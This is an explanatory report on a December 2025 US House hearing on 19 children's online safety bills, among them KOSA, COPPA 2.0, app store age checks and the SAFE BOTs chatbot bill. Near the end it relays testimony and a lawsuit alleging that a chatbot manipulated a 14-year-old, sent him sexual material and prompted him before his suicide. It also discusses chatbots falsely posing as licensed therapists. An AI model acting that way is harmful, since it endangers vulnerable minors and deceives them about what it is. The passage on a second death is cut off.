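# The December 2025 House Hearing on Children's Online Safety and AI Chatbot Bills

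## The hearing and the 19 bills before it

On 2 December 2025 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives took testimony on 19 bills about children's safety online. Some of the bills would put new duties on social media companies, app stores and the providers of AI chatbots. Others would only order a government agency, in most cases the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to study a problem or publish advice. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, would also enforce most of the new duties.

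The House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade held the hearing. Republicans chaired both the subcommittee and the full committee because they held the House majority. Gus Bilirakis of Florida chaired the subcommittee and sponsored the best-known bill on the list, the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Jan Schakowsky of Illinois was the subcommittee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the full committee's chair, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, its ranking member, also took part.

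In a legislative hearing, members question witnesses about specific bills but do not amend or vote on them. They amend a bill and decide whether to send it forward at a markup, usually first in the subcommittee and then in the full committee. The whole House then considers the bill in a floor vote, and the Senate must pass the same text before it can go to the president. Many of the 19 bills were later combined into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act, H.R. 7757). The full committee approved it by 28 votes to 24, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap*, and the House passed it in June 2026.

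Congress was trying to update the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 law that requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. States have since gone much further. In a memo to members, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2025), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's majority staff counted 19 states that require pornography sites to verify age, and more than a dozen with broader laws on app stores, social media or product design. The Supreme Court had upheld Texas's age-verification law for pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, but courts had temporarily blocked the vast majority of the broader laws on First Amendment free-speech grounds.

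Republicans drew their main drafting principle from those defeats. "A law that gets struck down protects no one," Guthrie said (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Congress's Bipartisan Child Online Safety Coalition is Unraveling*).

### The bills

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce Legislative Hearing on Protections for Children* (2025) lists six of the 19 bills as discussion drafts without numbers. Each of the six is marked below with an asterisk next to the number it received within days of the hearing. The sponsors are those on the hearing list.

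| Area | Bill | Number | Sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Kids Online Safety Act (House KOSA) | H.R. 6484* | Bilirakis (R) | Requires safeguards for minors, parental tools and audits |
| Platforms | RESET Act | H.R. 6488* | Houchin (R) | Bars under-16s from holding social media accounts |
| Platforms | Sammy's Law | H.R. 2657 | Wasserman Schultz (D), Carter (R) | Makes large platforms give access to outside safety software that a child or parent authorises |
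| Platforms | SCREEN Act | H.R. 1623 | Miller of Illinois (R) | Makes commercial pornography sites keep children out by technical age checks |
| Platforms | Algorithmic Choice and Transparency Act | H.R. 6253 | Cammack (R) | Gives minors, by default, a feed that does not draw on their personal data |
| App stores | App Store Accountability Act | H.R. 3149 | James (R) | Makes app stores verify age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads or buys |
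| App stores | Parents Over Platforms Act | H.R. 6333* | Auchincloss (D), Houchin (R) | Splits age checks and parental approval between app stores and developers |
| Data | Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA 2.0) | H.R. 6291 | Walberg (R), Lee of Florida (R) | Extends the 1998 law to teenagers and bans targeted advertising to minors |
| Data | Don't Sell Kids' Data Act | H.R. 6292 | Pallone (D) | Stops data brokers from collecting, using or keeping minors' data |
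| Data | SPY Kids Act | H.R. 6273 | Miller-Meeks (R) | Bans market research on under-13s and requires parental consent for it up to 17 |
| Messaging and games | Safe Messaging for Kids Act | H.R. 6257 | Dunn (R) | Bans disappearing messages for minors and gives parents control of direct messages |
| Messaging and games | Safer GAMING Act | H.R. 6265 | Kean (R) | Makes online games restrict minors' contact with other players unless a parent lifts the limits |
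| Chatbots | SAFE BOTs Act | H.R. 6489* | Houchin (R), Auchincloss (D) | Sets disclosure and safety duties for chatbots that minors use |
| Chatbots | AWARE Act | H.R. 5360 | Houchin (R), Auchincloss (D) | Directs the FTC to publish educational material on minors' use of chatbots |
| Education and research | Safe Social Media Act | H.R. 6290 | Bentz (R), Schrier (D) | Orders a study of minors' social media use |
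| Education and research | No Fentanyl on Social Media Act | H.R. 6259 | Evans (R), Dingell (D) | Orders a report on how minors get fentanyl through social media |
| Education and research | Promoting a Safe Internet for Minors Act | H.R. 6289 | Lee of Florida (R), Soto (D) | Orders a national education campaign |
| Education and research | Kids Internet Safety Partnership Act | H.R. 6437* | Fry (R) | Sets up a Commerce Department partnership to publish best practices |
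| Education and research | Assessing Safety Tools for Parents and Minors Act | H.R. 6499* | Fulcher (R), Landsman (D) | Orders an FTC review of the industry's own safety efforts |

Eight of the bills had sponsors from both parties. Five of those eight deal only with research or education, which suggests that the parties found it easier to agree on studying the problem than on regulating it. The two most ambitious bills, House KOSA and COPPA 2.0, had only Republican sponsors, although Kathy Castor of Florida had been the lead Democrat on earlier versions of both.

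Most of the bills that bind companies treat a violation as an "unfair or deceptive act or practice", which the FTC already polices. Several also let state attorneys general sue. According to the staff, only Pallone's data broker bill included a private right of action, which would let individuals sue. Democrats worried about relying on the FTC because the agency had lost staff and had no Democratic commissioners left after President Trump moved to fire them. Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, asked who would be left to do the work.

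Members also complained about bills missing from the list. Pallone (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, most regretted the absence of a general privacy law covering adults as well as children. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted the list to include their App Store Freedom Act, which would make Apple and Google allow rival app stores on their phones. They argued that competition would produce better tools for parents.

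### Guthrie's layers

Bilirakis said that the bills "are not stand-alone solutions" (The Washington Times, 2025), and Guthrie explained how they were supposed to fit together. In his opening statement, reproduced in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025), Guthrie asked members to picture a 14-year-old trying to download a social media app. Before the child logs in, there is an age check and a parent gives consent. Once the company knows the child's age, the privacy protections of COPPA 2.0 begin. Other bills cover what parents can monitor, which apps the child can reach, how an app presents information and what it does with the child's data. House KOSA adds parental controls and limits on harmful design features.

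Fourteen is a useful age for the example because the 1998 law protects no one over 12. Much of the plan depends on its first step, age assurance, which is the general term for any method of establishing a user's age. Methods range from asking for a birthday, to using software that estimates age, to age verification, which means checking something like an identity document. A separate legal question is the knowledge standard, which defines what a company must know about a user's age before its duties to that user begin. A strict age check at the app store does little for the 14-year-old if the law lets the app's developer ignore the result. A demanding knowledge standard, however, may push companies to check everyone.

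The layers fit together less neatly than Guthrie suggested. The App Store Accountability Act and the Parents Over Platforms Act are competing designs for the same layer, and Congress would have to choose between them or reconcile them. The RESET Act is even harder to place because it would bar Guthrie's 14-year-old from having a social media account. Most of the protections in the layers below would then have no effect on those platforms until the child turned 16.

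### The four witnesses

Marc Berkman runs the Organization for Social Media Safety, a consumer protection group that teaches safety skills in schools. His priority was Sammy's Law, which would let a family connect outside software to a child's accounts and receive an alert when, for example, the child was being bullied or offered drugs. Berkman argued that such alerts had already saved lives and that companies with a financial interest in children's attention would not protect them on their own. Pallone, one of the bill's critics, warned against giving third parties access to children's data and noted that some teenagers live with parents who neglect or abuse them.

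Joel Thayer, a lawyer, is president of the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank that seeks bipartisan technology policy and had helped develop the frameworks behind some of the bills. He supported the App Store Accountability Act, the SCREEN Act and House KOSA, and told members that recent Supreme Court decisions had left room for them. He preferred laws with specific duties to general ones, because a company would know what it had to do and an enforcer would know when it had failed.

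Paul Lekas, a senior executive at the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 members, spoke for the industry. He accepted limits on collecting young people's data and on advertising to them based on their online behaviour, but wanted to keep contextual advertising, which is based on the page rather than the person viewing it. He opposed mandatory age verification because, he argued, it would collect sensitive data, often government IDs, from adults as well as children. The association also wanted one national law instead of differing state laws.

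Democrats invited Kate Ruane, director of the Free Expression Project at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Ruane wanted a general privacy law, strong safeguards on any age checks, and respect for minors' right to speak and read online. When the group asked teenagers and parents about such proposals, both were uneasy about age assurance and preferred to have parents declare a child's age.

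Ruane's sharpest objection concerned preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Many of the bills contained a "relates to" clause, which overrides any state law connected with the federal law's subject. The narrower alternative, conflict preemption, overrides only state laws that contradict or obstruct the federal law. Both Ruane, the minority's witness, and Thayer told members that they could use less restrictive wording.

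The witnesses did not divide along party lines on KOSA either. The Senate version contains a duty of care, which requires platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent named harms to minors. Bilirakis had removed it from the House version, which angered several Democrats. But the Democrats' own witness, Ruane, called the Senate's duty "overly broad" and thought the House text was a move in the right direction, as did Lekas.

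### The people who did not testify

Berkman introduced two of the bereaved parents in the audience. Rose Bronstein's son Nate died by suicide at 15 after severe bullying over social media. Samuel Chapman's son Sammy, for whom Sammy's Law is named, died at 16 after taking a fentanyl-laced drug that a dealer had sold him through social media. Schakowsky, who had met three bereaved mothers the day before, told the subcommittee in a prepared statement, "These bills are not enough!"

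Castor objected that none of these parents was on the panel. The panel also had no young person, psychologist or paediatrician, and none of the former technology employees who had described what their companies knew about harm to children. Castor called the House versions of KOSA and COPPA 2.0 a "gift" to large technology companies and a "slap in the face" to parents and advocates, as K-12 Dive also reported. The complaint about the panel has some force, because all four witnesses led or represented organisations with a position on policy, and members at a hearing on design features could not question anyone who had built one. Written evidence filled part of the gap, since the documents that the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) placed in the record include Senate testimony by two former Meta researchers, Cayce Savage and Jason Sattizahn.

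Two weeks earlier, on 18 November, the same committee's Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, chaired by John Joyce of Pennsylvania, held a narrower hearing on the risks and benefits of AI chatbots. The witnesses were two psychiatrists, Marlynn Wei and John Torous, and Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations Hearing on November 18, 2025* (2025), prepared by staff, cited a survey from late 2024 in which 26 percent of teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, double the share a year earlier. Staff also cited lawsuits by families who blamed chatbots for a child's suicide, but cautioned that there was little data on how many minors used chatbots or for how long.

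Wei told members that children often start using chatbots for homework and then develop something more like a relationship with them, and that nobody yet knows the long-term effects. Torous suggested thinking of a chatbot as a self-help book, and said it should stop and refer the user to a person when the conversation turns to deeper problems. Both exchanges appear in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on O&I Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbots*. On 2 December, Guthrie referred to that hearing when presenting the SAFE BOTs and AWARE Acts.

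### The markup of 11 December

The subcommittee met again nine days later to amend the bills and vote. It sent all 18 on its agenda to the full committee (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*). Some had gained bipartisan support since the hearing. Pallone welcomed that the SPY Kids and Safer GAMING Acts now had sponsors from both parties, and Landsman had joined Fry on the Kids Internet Safety Partnership Act.

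The two flagship bills advanced with Republicans in favour and Democrats against, House KOSA by 13 votes to 10 and COPPA 2.0 by 14 to 10, according to IAPP's *COPPA 2.0, KOSA among 18 children's online safety bills advanced*. Pallone said he opposed both because they would broadly preempt state law. Cammack, who voted for House KOSA, was "furious" that the App Store Freedom Act was still off the agenda and blamed pressure from large technology companies. Guthrie replied that the act was mainly a competition bill.

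The RESET Act was the only bill from the hearing that did not reach the markup. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Markup on December 11, 2025* (2025) omits it from the agenda and gives no reason. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, had formally introduced the bill on 5 December, so it was not left out for lack of a bill number. It was also the bluntest of the 19 bills. The draft text of the US House of Representatives' *Reducing Exploitative Social Media Exposure for Teens Act* (2025) would have required platforms to find the accounts of users they knew to be under 16, notify those users, close the accounts within 30 days of the notice and delete the personal data.

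Houchin later gave up the ban. On 1 September 2026, she announced that the subcommittee had approved a rewritten bill, renamed the GUARDIAN Act (Office of Rep. Erin Houchin, *Rep. Houchin Bills to Protect Children Online, Combat Scams Advance Subcommittee Markup*, 2026). Under the bill, a child could use social media if a parent consented to the platform's processing of the child's data, and the account would be closed if the parent later withdrew consent.

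## What platforms and app stores would owe to minors

Except for the RESET Act, the social media bills at the hearing would let teenagers use these services but change what companies offer them. KOSA had come closest to becoming law. In July 2024 the Senate passed a package containing KOSA and COPPA 2.0 by 91 votes to 3, and that September the House committee approved its own versions by voice vote, as Miller reported in *Pair of Child Online Safety Bills Advance* (2024). The full House never voted on either.

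Senators Marsha Blackburn (R-Tenn.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) reintroduced KOSA in May 2025 with support from both parties' Senate leaders. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*, a key revision bars the government from enforcing the duty of care based on users' protected speech.

### Two versions of KOSA

Under the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), a platform that creates or introduces a design feature would have to take reasonable care to prevent or reduce certain harms to minors. A design feature is anything that leads minors to use the platform more often or for longer, such as infinite scrolling, notifications or personalised recommendations. This duty of care applies where a reasonable person would agree that the company could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributed to it.

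The Senate's list of harms includes eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, substance use disorders and compulsive use. Depression and anxiety count if a clinician could diagnose them and they are linked to compulsive use. The list also covers violence and severe harassment, sexual exploitation, drugs and other restricted products, and financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices.

Bilirakis replaced this duty with an obligation to maintain "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on four harms: threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and other restricted products, and financial harm from deception. The text he offered at the December markup, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6484* (2025), also adjusts the obligation to a company's size and to what is technically feasible. It omits every mental health harm on the Senate's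 list.

The KIDS Act kept this approach to harms but changed several other provisions. The table compares the three texts, all of which define a minor as someone under 17. The KIDS Act details come from *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

| Provision | Senate KOSA, May 2025 | House KOSA, December 2025 | House-passed KIDS Act, June 2026 |
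|---|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in designing features | Reasonable policies on four harms | Reasonable policies on four harms |
| Services covered | Social platforms, online games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors are likely to use | Services mainly for sharing users' content, with searchable profiles, features that promote engagement, and use of personal data | Nearly the same as in December |
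| When a company "knows" a user is a minor | Actual knowledge, or knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply | Actual knowledge or wilful disregard | Knew or should have known |
| Control over recommendations | Minors can opt out or limit categories | None | Minors can opt out or limit categories |
| Parental tools | Parents see settings and time spent, limit time and purchases, and change settings for under-13s | The same | The same, plus alerts about first-time message requests and a way to turn off messaging for under-13s |
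| Independent audits | Yearly, for community platforms with more than 10 million monthly US users | Yearly, for every covered platform | Yearly, for every covered platform |
| State attorneys general | Can enforce only the rules on safeguards, disclosure and audits, not the duty of care | Can enforce the whole bill | Can enforce the whole bill |

Although the House text is weaker than the Senate bill in some ways, it would require audits of every covered platform, including those too small to be audited under the Senate bill. But it would require platforms to publish only usage figures, such as how many minors use the service, how long they spend there and how often they use the safeguards. The Senate bill would also require a public evaluation of whether the safeguards work. The Congressional Research Service notes that one study found some platforms' child safety features did not work as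 described.

The two chambers also differ on interfaces that steer people away from safety settings. The Senate would prohibit a design that has the purpose or substantial effect of undermining a user's choice. The House would prohibit such a design only if the company knowingly used it for that purpose, which is much harder to prove.

### A feed that promotes eating disorders

Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, told the hearing that TikTok had sent 13-year-olds more content about self-harm and eating disorders. If a 15-year-old watches a few dieting videos, the recommendation system might show increasingly extreme ones until much of the feed is advice on how to starve.

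The Senate bill treats a recommendation system as a design feature and lists eating disorders among its harms. The FTC would need to show that a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm, that the system contributed to it and that the company had not taken reasonable care. A company that had tested its recommendations on teenage accounts and limited repeated dieting videos would have a good defence, unlike one that had ignored warnings from its own researchers. A teenager could still look for the videos, because the bill does not require platforms to block deliberate searches. If the platform knew the user's age, it would also have to offer a chronological feed.

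Under the December House text, the company would need no policy on eating disorders. The parents could limit their teenager's time on the app and report the harm, and the company would have to give them a substantive answer within 10 days. It would also have to offer limits on features that cause compulsive use, but those limits cover how long the teenager watches, not what the app recommends.

The House-passed KIDS Act comes closer to the Senate bill because it would let teenagers turn off personalised recommendations or restrict the categories recommended. But families would still have to use those controls themselves, and companies would have no specific duty to change a feed that was making a child ill.

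### Whether a narrower law is a better one

Trahan said large technology companies had "gutted and co-opted" KOSA and COPPA 2.0. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and paediatrician who had co-led the previous House version, called the new KOSA "toothless". Castor entered into the record a letter from 408 organisations and another from more than 300 parents, both urging Congress to pass the Senate version. The advocacy group Common Sense Media said in its *Statement on the House Version of the Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) that it was also "deeply disappointed".

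The critics correctly described how the text treats mental health. Bilirakis answered that a broader law would not survive in court. "Don't mistake durability for weakness," he told members, according to the transcript Hendrix published. Lekas agreed, arguing that a vague duty of care would make companies filter content based on subjective ideas of harm.

In the fullest version of this argument, Ruane said companies would have to guess which content might harm children, knowing that the FTC would later judge their guesses. Their safest course, Ruane argued, would be to remove anything controversial, such as LGBTQ material and posts about climate change or armed conflict. Ruane thought the House list was better because it mostly concerned content that was already illegal.

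Ruane objected to more than preemption in the House bills. For example, the wording of House COPPA 2.0 might let parents delete what their teenagers had posted. When Ruane's organisation asked families about such a power, parents found it burdensome and teenagers found it invasive.

Supporters can partly answer the free-speech objection to the Senate bill by pointing out that it regulates features rather than posts and forbids enforcement based on viewpoint. But in the eating-disorder example, a regulator would still have to look at the videos to find the harm, because the same recommendation system is harmless when it suggests football clips. Infinite scrolling can keep a child awake whatever is on the screen, so the objection is much weaker against a duty to prevent compulsive use. The House still removed compulsive use from its list of harms, too.

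Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, accepted that developers should have a duty to users but called it "lazy legislating" to leave that duty undefined. He said that if a platform must take down a post reported as bullying, Congress should specify whether it has two days, one day or an hour. This is a fair criticism of the Senate bill, but it also applies to the House bill, whose "reasonable policies" standard leaves a court to decide what is reasonable. Roll Call reported that opponents of the House-passed version considered that standard too weak.

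### What the court rulings support

Whether a bill would survive a court challenge depends heavily on the test the court applies. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that laws that restrict speech because of its content can face strict scrutiny, the hardest test to satisfy. Content-neutral laws may face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A law that does not restrict speech at all usually needs only a conceivable rational basis, and courts have placed some limits on design features in this category.

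Members and witnesses relied on several rulings, none of which settles whether courts would uphold these bills. Lekas said the Ninth Circuit appeals court warned in a 2024 decision that making platforms assess the risk of harm can turn a rule about design into a rule about content. That warning supports Bilirakis's decision to drop the duty of care, since the Senate bill requires a similar assessment.

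The Supreme Court's *Paxton* decision helps the SCREEN Act more than the other bills. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law on sexual material harmful to minors. In cases that don't involve such material, some courts have applied strict scrutiny to limits on minors' access to platforms and found them unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service. An age check for every app in a store resembles the Texas law less than an age check on a pornography site does.

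Thayer said that in *TikTok v. Garland* the Supreme Court rejected the idea that merely regulating an algorithm raises a First Amendment question. That claim is too confident as a guide to these bills. The Congressional Research Service notes that platforms may engage in protected expression when they decide how to order and organise content, which is much of what a recommendation algorithm does.

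Houchin cited a recent Eleventh Circuit ruling in favour of a Florida law to defend the RESET Act, and Thayer agreed that Congress could adopt a similar rule. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, said Florida's law lets 14- and 15-year-olds use social media with a parent's consent. The RESET Act had no such exception. Ruane opposed a flat ban because minors use social media to read news, do schoolwork and talk to their families. The House left the RESET Act out of the KIDS Act.

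House KOSA may not survive in court either. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators think both chambers' definitions of a covered platform could be challenged, because definitions in state laws have led to litigation.

### What a company must know

Most of the safeguards apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. Suppose a 13-year-old gives a false birth year and then posts about starting eighth grade. Under an actual-knowledge test, the company has no duty unless it has learned the child's age. The Congressional Research Service explains that under a wilful-disregard test, an enforcer would probably have to show that the company believed the user was very likely a minor and deliberately avoided finding out. A "should have known" test is easier to meet, because the enforcer only has to show that a reasonably diligent company would have learned the truth.

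At the time of the hearing, House COPPA 2.0 applied different knowledge tests to different companies. Ruane said the vast majority would remain under the actual-knowledge test in the 1998 law, while the Senate version would apply an updated test to all companies. Castor thought the House was weakening a standard critical to holding companies accountable. Ruane said the balance was difficult because a company that knows children are using its service should not be able to ignore it, but a stricter test could encourage age checks across the whole internet.

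The House later moved towards Castor's position. The KIDS Act uses the "should have known" standard in both KOSA and COPPA 2.0. Its privacy protections also cover 17-year-olds, whom KOSA leaves out. The law firm Pillsbury notes that 13-year-olds would move into the privacy law's "child" category.

Both the KOSA provisions in the KIDS Act and the Senate bill state that platforms need not verify users' ages. But the Congressional Research Service expects that some companies might check ages to be sure of complying, while others might change their services for everyone.

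### Checking age at the app store

Obernolte, who had run a company that developed apps, wanted a phone's operating system to verify the user's age once and pass the result to the apps. A typical phone might hold a hundred apps. If each one verified age separately, the phone's owner would hand over private information a hundred times and create a hundred targets for criminals.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *App Store Accountability Act* (2025), which John James of Michigan sponsored, would put that single check in the app store. It covers stores with more than 5 million US users. For Guthrie's 14-year-old, it would work like this:

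1. The child opens an account. The store asks for the child's age and verifies the age category, which is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. It can use any commercially available method that is reasonably designed to be accurate.
2. The store links the child's account to a parental account. It must have verified that the holder is an adult, but the definition of a parental account does not require proof that this adult is the child's parent.
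3. The child tries to download a social media app. The parent sees what data the app collects and shares, how the developer protects it, and any age rating or content description. The download goes ahead only if the parent agrees. The same rule applies to purchases inside the app.
4. The store sends the developer a signal with the child's age category and the parent's decision. It does not have to send a birth date or identity document.
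5. The developer must use the signal. Receiving it counts as actual knowledge of the child's age category.
6. If the developer makes a significant change, such as adding advertisements or collecting a new type of data, the store must ask the parent again.

The fifth step would remove much of the argument over knowledge standards, because a developer that received the signal could not claim it believed the child was an adult. The step would not help when a child opened the same service in a web browser.

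James compared app stores to corner shops, which must not sell tobacco or alcohol to children. James cited a poll, commissioned by the Digital Childhood Alliance, in which 88 percent of parents wanted app stores to require parental approval. Thayer argued that Apple and Google already knew their users' ages better than any other company. Thayer said that three states had passed similar laws and that the Texas law had led Apple to build the necessary tools.

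Checking age only once reduces the privacy risk but does not remove it, because adults opening accounts would also have to prove their age. Ruane warned that a breach could expose people's IDs or biometric data, and that age checks can deter people from reading about sensitive subjects. Some methods also work less well for people who are not white. The bill does limit stores to the data they strictly need and requires them to protect it with measures such as encryption.

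A second weakness is that parents need accurate information about an app to make a good decision. Cammack told the hearing that Apple had rated an app for making fake nude images as suitable for four-year-olds. Parents might also stop reading the requests if they had to approve every calculator and weather app. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 Age Assurance Report* (2026), which studied a state bill with the same name as the House bill, recommended independent audits of age ratings. It also recommended requiring parental consent only for apps that involve purchases or are rated above the user's age category.

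The Parents Over Platforms Act is closer to that recommendation. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff, stores would establish a user's age category and let parents approve apps. Developers would have to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to find out whether a user was a minor, and get a parent's consent before letting a minor use an app unsuitable for minors. The bill would also give stores and developers legal protection for certain actions. This system would be less burdensome for families and companies, but it would bring back some of the repeated checking that Obernolte wanted to avoid.

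The Congressional Research Service lists neither app store bill among the measures in the House-passed KIDS Act. The House therefore made platforms responsible for users whose age they "should have known" without creating the app store signal that would give them that information. That could push platforms to run their own age checks.

### Who would enforce the duties

Ruane told members that laws are "only as good as their enforcement mechanisms". Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, demanded that Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two FTC commissioners whom Trump had moved to fire, be reinstated. Soto complained that the courts were taking too long to deal with the dismissals. Ruane feared that a partisan FTC might be lenient with companies close to the president and pursue people the administration disliked, including transgender people and their families.

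Under the Senate bill, state attorneys general could sue over safeguards, disclosures and audits, but only the FTC could enforce the duty of care. This is awkward for the bill's supporters because the provision advocates most wanted would depend entirely on an agency that Democrats had come to distrust. House KOSA gives the states a larger role, which Thayer and Berkman both welcomed.

Ruane also wanted families to be able to sue, partly because official penalties can be too small to matter. Disney, a $200 billion company, had recently faced a $10 million penalty over children's privacy. Lekas replied that private lawsuits often concern technical violations that harmed nobody, and that the legal costs fall hardest on small firms. Obernolte said lawsuits under a California labour law had driven businesses in his district to close.

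A right to sue only over proven harm would have answered much of Lekas's objection, but the KIDS Act relies on the FTC and state attorneys general for enforcement. Pallone's data broker bill would have let families seek triple damages and stopped companies from forcing them into private arbitration. It would also have banned brokers from holding minors' data, whereas the KIDS Act requires brokers that knowingly sell such data to register with the FTC.

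## What the chatbot bills would require

House KOSA covers services where people share content with one another, so it would not apply to a company that offers only a chatbot. Houchin and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to fill that gap with two bills. The SAFE BOTs Act would impose duties on chatbot providers, and the AWARE Act would have the FTC publish advice for families and schools.

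### The duties in the SAFE BOTs Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE BOTs Act* (2025), a provider would have five duties towards a user it knew to be a minor:

- It could not offer a chatbot that tells the user it is a licensed professional, such as a doctor or therapist, unless that is true.
- It would have to disclose that the chatbot is an AI system and not a person, at the start of the first conversation and whenever the user asks.
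- It would have to give details of a suicide and crisis hotline whenever the user raises suicide.
- It would need reasonable policies to ensure that the chatbot advises a break after three hours of continuous conversation.
- It would need reasonable policies to "address" sexual material harmful to minors, gambling, and illegal drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

The ban on false claims covers only claims to hold a licence. A chatbot could discuss a teenager's depression like a therapist, and the provider would break no rule as long as the chatbot never claimed to be one. The bill's long title mentions a notice that chatbots "do not provide advice from licensed professionals", but no clause requires one.

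Under the text of the disclosure rule, a teenager who talked to the same companion character every night for a year might see the notice only once, on the first night, unless they asked. That is less than Houchin described when she told the hearing that, with the rule, "kids always know that they're talking to software".

The break rule applies only to a "continuous and uninterrupted" conversation, and the bill does not define an interruption. A teenager who talked to a chatbot for two hours before school and two more in the evening would not reach the limit. One who did reach it could ignore the advice to take a break and keep talking. Providers would have even more freedom in how their policies "address" a subject such as gambling. They could block it, attach a warning or do something milder.

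The FTC would enforce these duties. State attorneys general could also sue in state or federal court for an injunction or for damages on behalf of residents, but not while a federal case against the same company over the same violation was under way. The duties would begin a year after the bill became law.

The bill would also order the National Institutes of Health to run a four-year longitudinal study of chatbots and minors' mental health, following the same people over time. It would examine benefits as well as risks, including effects on loneliness, social skills, depression and suicidal thoughts. This would help address the lack of long-term evidence that Wei had described at the November hearing. The timetable is odd because the report would be due within four years of enactment, which leaves no time to recruit participants before a four-year study or analyse the results after it.

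The bill Houchin introduced on 5 December has the same operative text as the draft members had at the hearing, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE BOTs Act* (2025) of 21 November. The two versions differ only in the long title, which has two typing errors in the introduced bill.

### Which users and services would count

The bill defines a chatbot as any consumer AI system that converses in natural language, which includes general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps that play a character. Its duties apply to whoever provides the chatbot directly to consumers, so a company that only supplied the underlying model for another firm's app would probably have none.

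A website or app is exempt if its chat function is incidental to its predominant purpose. A shoe shop's help assistant would clearly be exempt. An AI companion inside a social media app is a harder case, because the company could argue that the companion is incidental to a service for sharing posts, no matter how long teenagers spend talking to it.

The bill defines a minor as someone under 17. Its duties apply only if the provider actually knows that a user is a minor, or would know if not for wilful disregard.

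The first user is 15 and enters a true date of birth when opening an account. The provider therefore has actual knowledge of the user's age, and every duty applies.

Another 15-year-old asks for help with ninth-grade algebra on a chatbot that never asks for an age. A careful reader would guess that this user is about 14 or 15, but missing a clue is not wilful disregard, which means deliberately avoiding the truth. If the provider's system answered the question without looking for signs of age, the provider would probably have no duties to this teenager, including any duty to give the hotline details.

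The third teenager tells the provider that they are 17. The provider knows their age but still has no duties, because the bill does not count a 17-year-old as a minor.

The definition of sexual material covers only pictures, films and other visual depictions, although chatbots communicate mostly in words. A provider would need a policy on explicit images but not on text-only sexual role-play, even with a user who had said they were 13.

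### Advice from the FTC

Houchin said the AWARE Act would give parents and teachers information on how chatbots work, what warning signs to look for and where to find help. It would put no duties on companies. Houchin introduced the bill in September 2025, and on 11 December the subcommittee replaced its text with an amended version and advanced it by voice vote, according to Congress Docket's *AWARE Act* (2025).

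The version the House later passed, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the FTC a year to publish resources for parents, educators and minors. The resources must cover the risks and benefits of chatbots, privacy and data collection, and good practice for parents. The FTC would model them on Youville, one of its existing programmes. Houchin's red flags are not among the required topics, although the FTC could include them under risks.

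### Whether the bill depends on checking ages

At the hearing, Mullin objected that the SAFE BOTs Act would need sensitive age-verification data "for it to be effective", and that companies had not always stored such data safely. Mullin's other objection was that a chatbot should not impersonate a licensed professional to anyone, adult or child.

Under one clause, the bill does not require providers to collect any information about age that they do not already collect in the normal course of business. Read literally, this clause answers the objection about data, because a provider whose chatbot never asks for users' ages would not have to start asking.

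But Mullin's point was about effectiveness, and the clause makes that problem worse. Providers that don't have to ask users' ages often won't know them, so the second 15-year-old stays unprotected. Not requiring age checks protects users' privacy, but it means the bill will miss many of the children it is meant to help.

Mullin's other objection suggests how a provider could meet some of the requirements without knowing users' ages. The provider could bar the chatbot from making false professional claims to anyone, tell every user that the chatbot is an AI, and give a hotline number to any user who mentions suicide. This might be simpler than sorting users by age. Only the policies on sexual material, gambling, drugs and alcohol require a provider to distinguish children from adults, because adults may lawfully see or discuss much of what those policies would restrict.

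Ruane agreed that chatbots should not present themselves as mental health professionals without a licence, and argued that the bills as a group did not focus enough on chatbots. Ruane called generative AI services "data vacuums" that collect very private information from children. The SAFE BOTs Act has no rules on what a provider may do with private information a child shares, so any limits would have to come from COPPA 2.0.

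### The deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine

Members cited two deaths to explain why chatbots needed rules. Soto described one of them, the death of Sewell Setzer III, a ninth grader from central Florida who died by suicide in 2024, aged 14. In the transcript Hendrix published, Soto said a chatbot had prompted the boy before his death. Soto also recounted Senate testimony by the boy's mother, Megan Garcia, that the chatbot had manipulated her son and sent him sexually explicit material. Garcia had filed a wrongful death lawsuit. Soto said the case showed why Congress needed bills like the SAFE BOTs Act.

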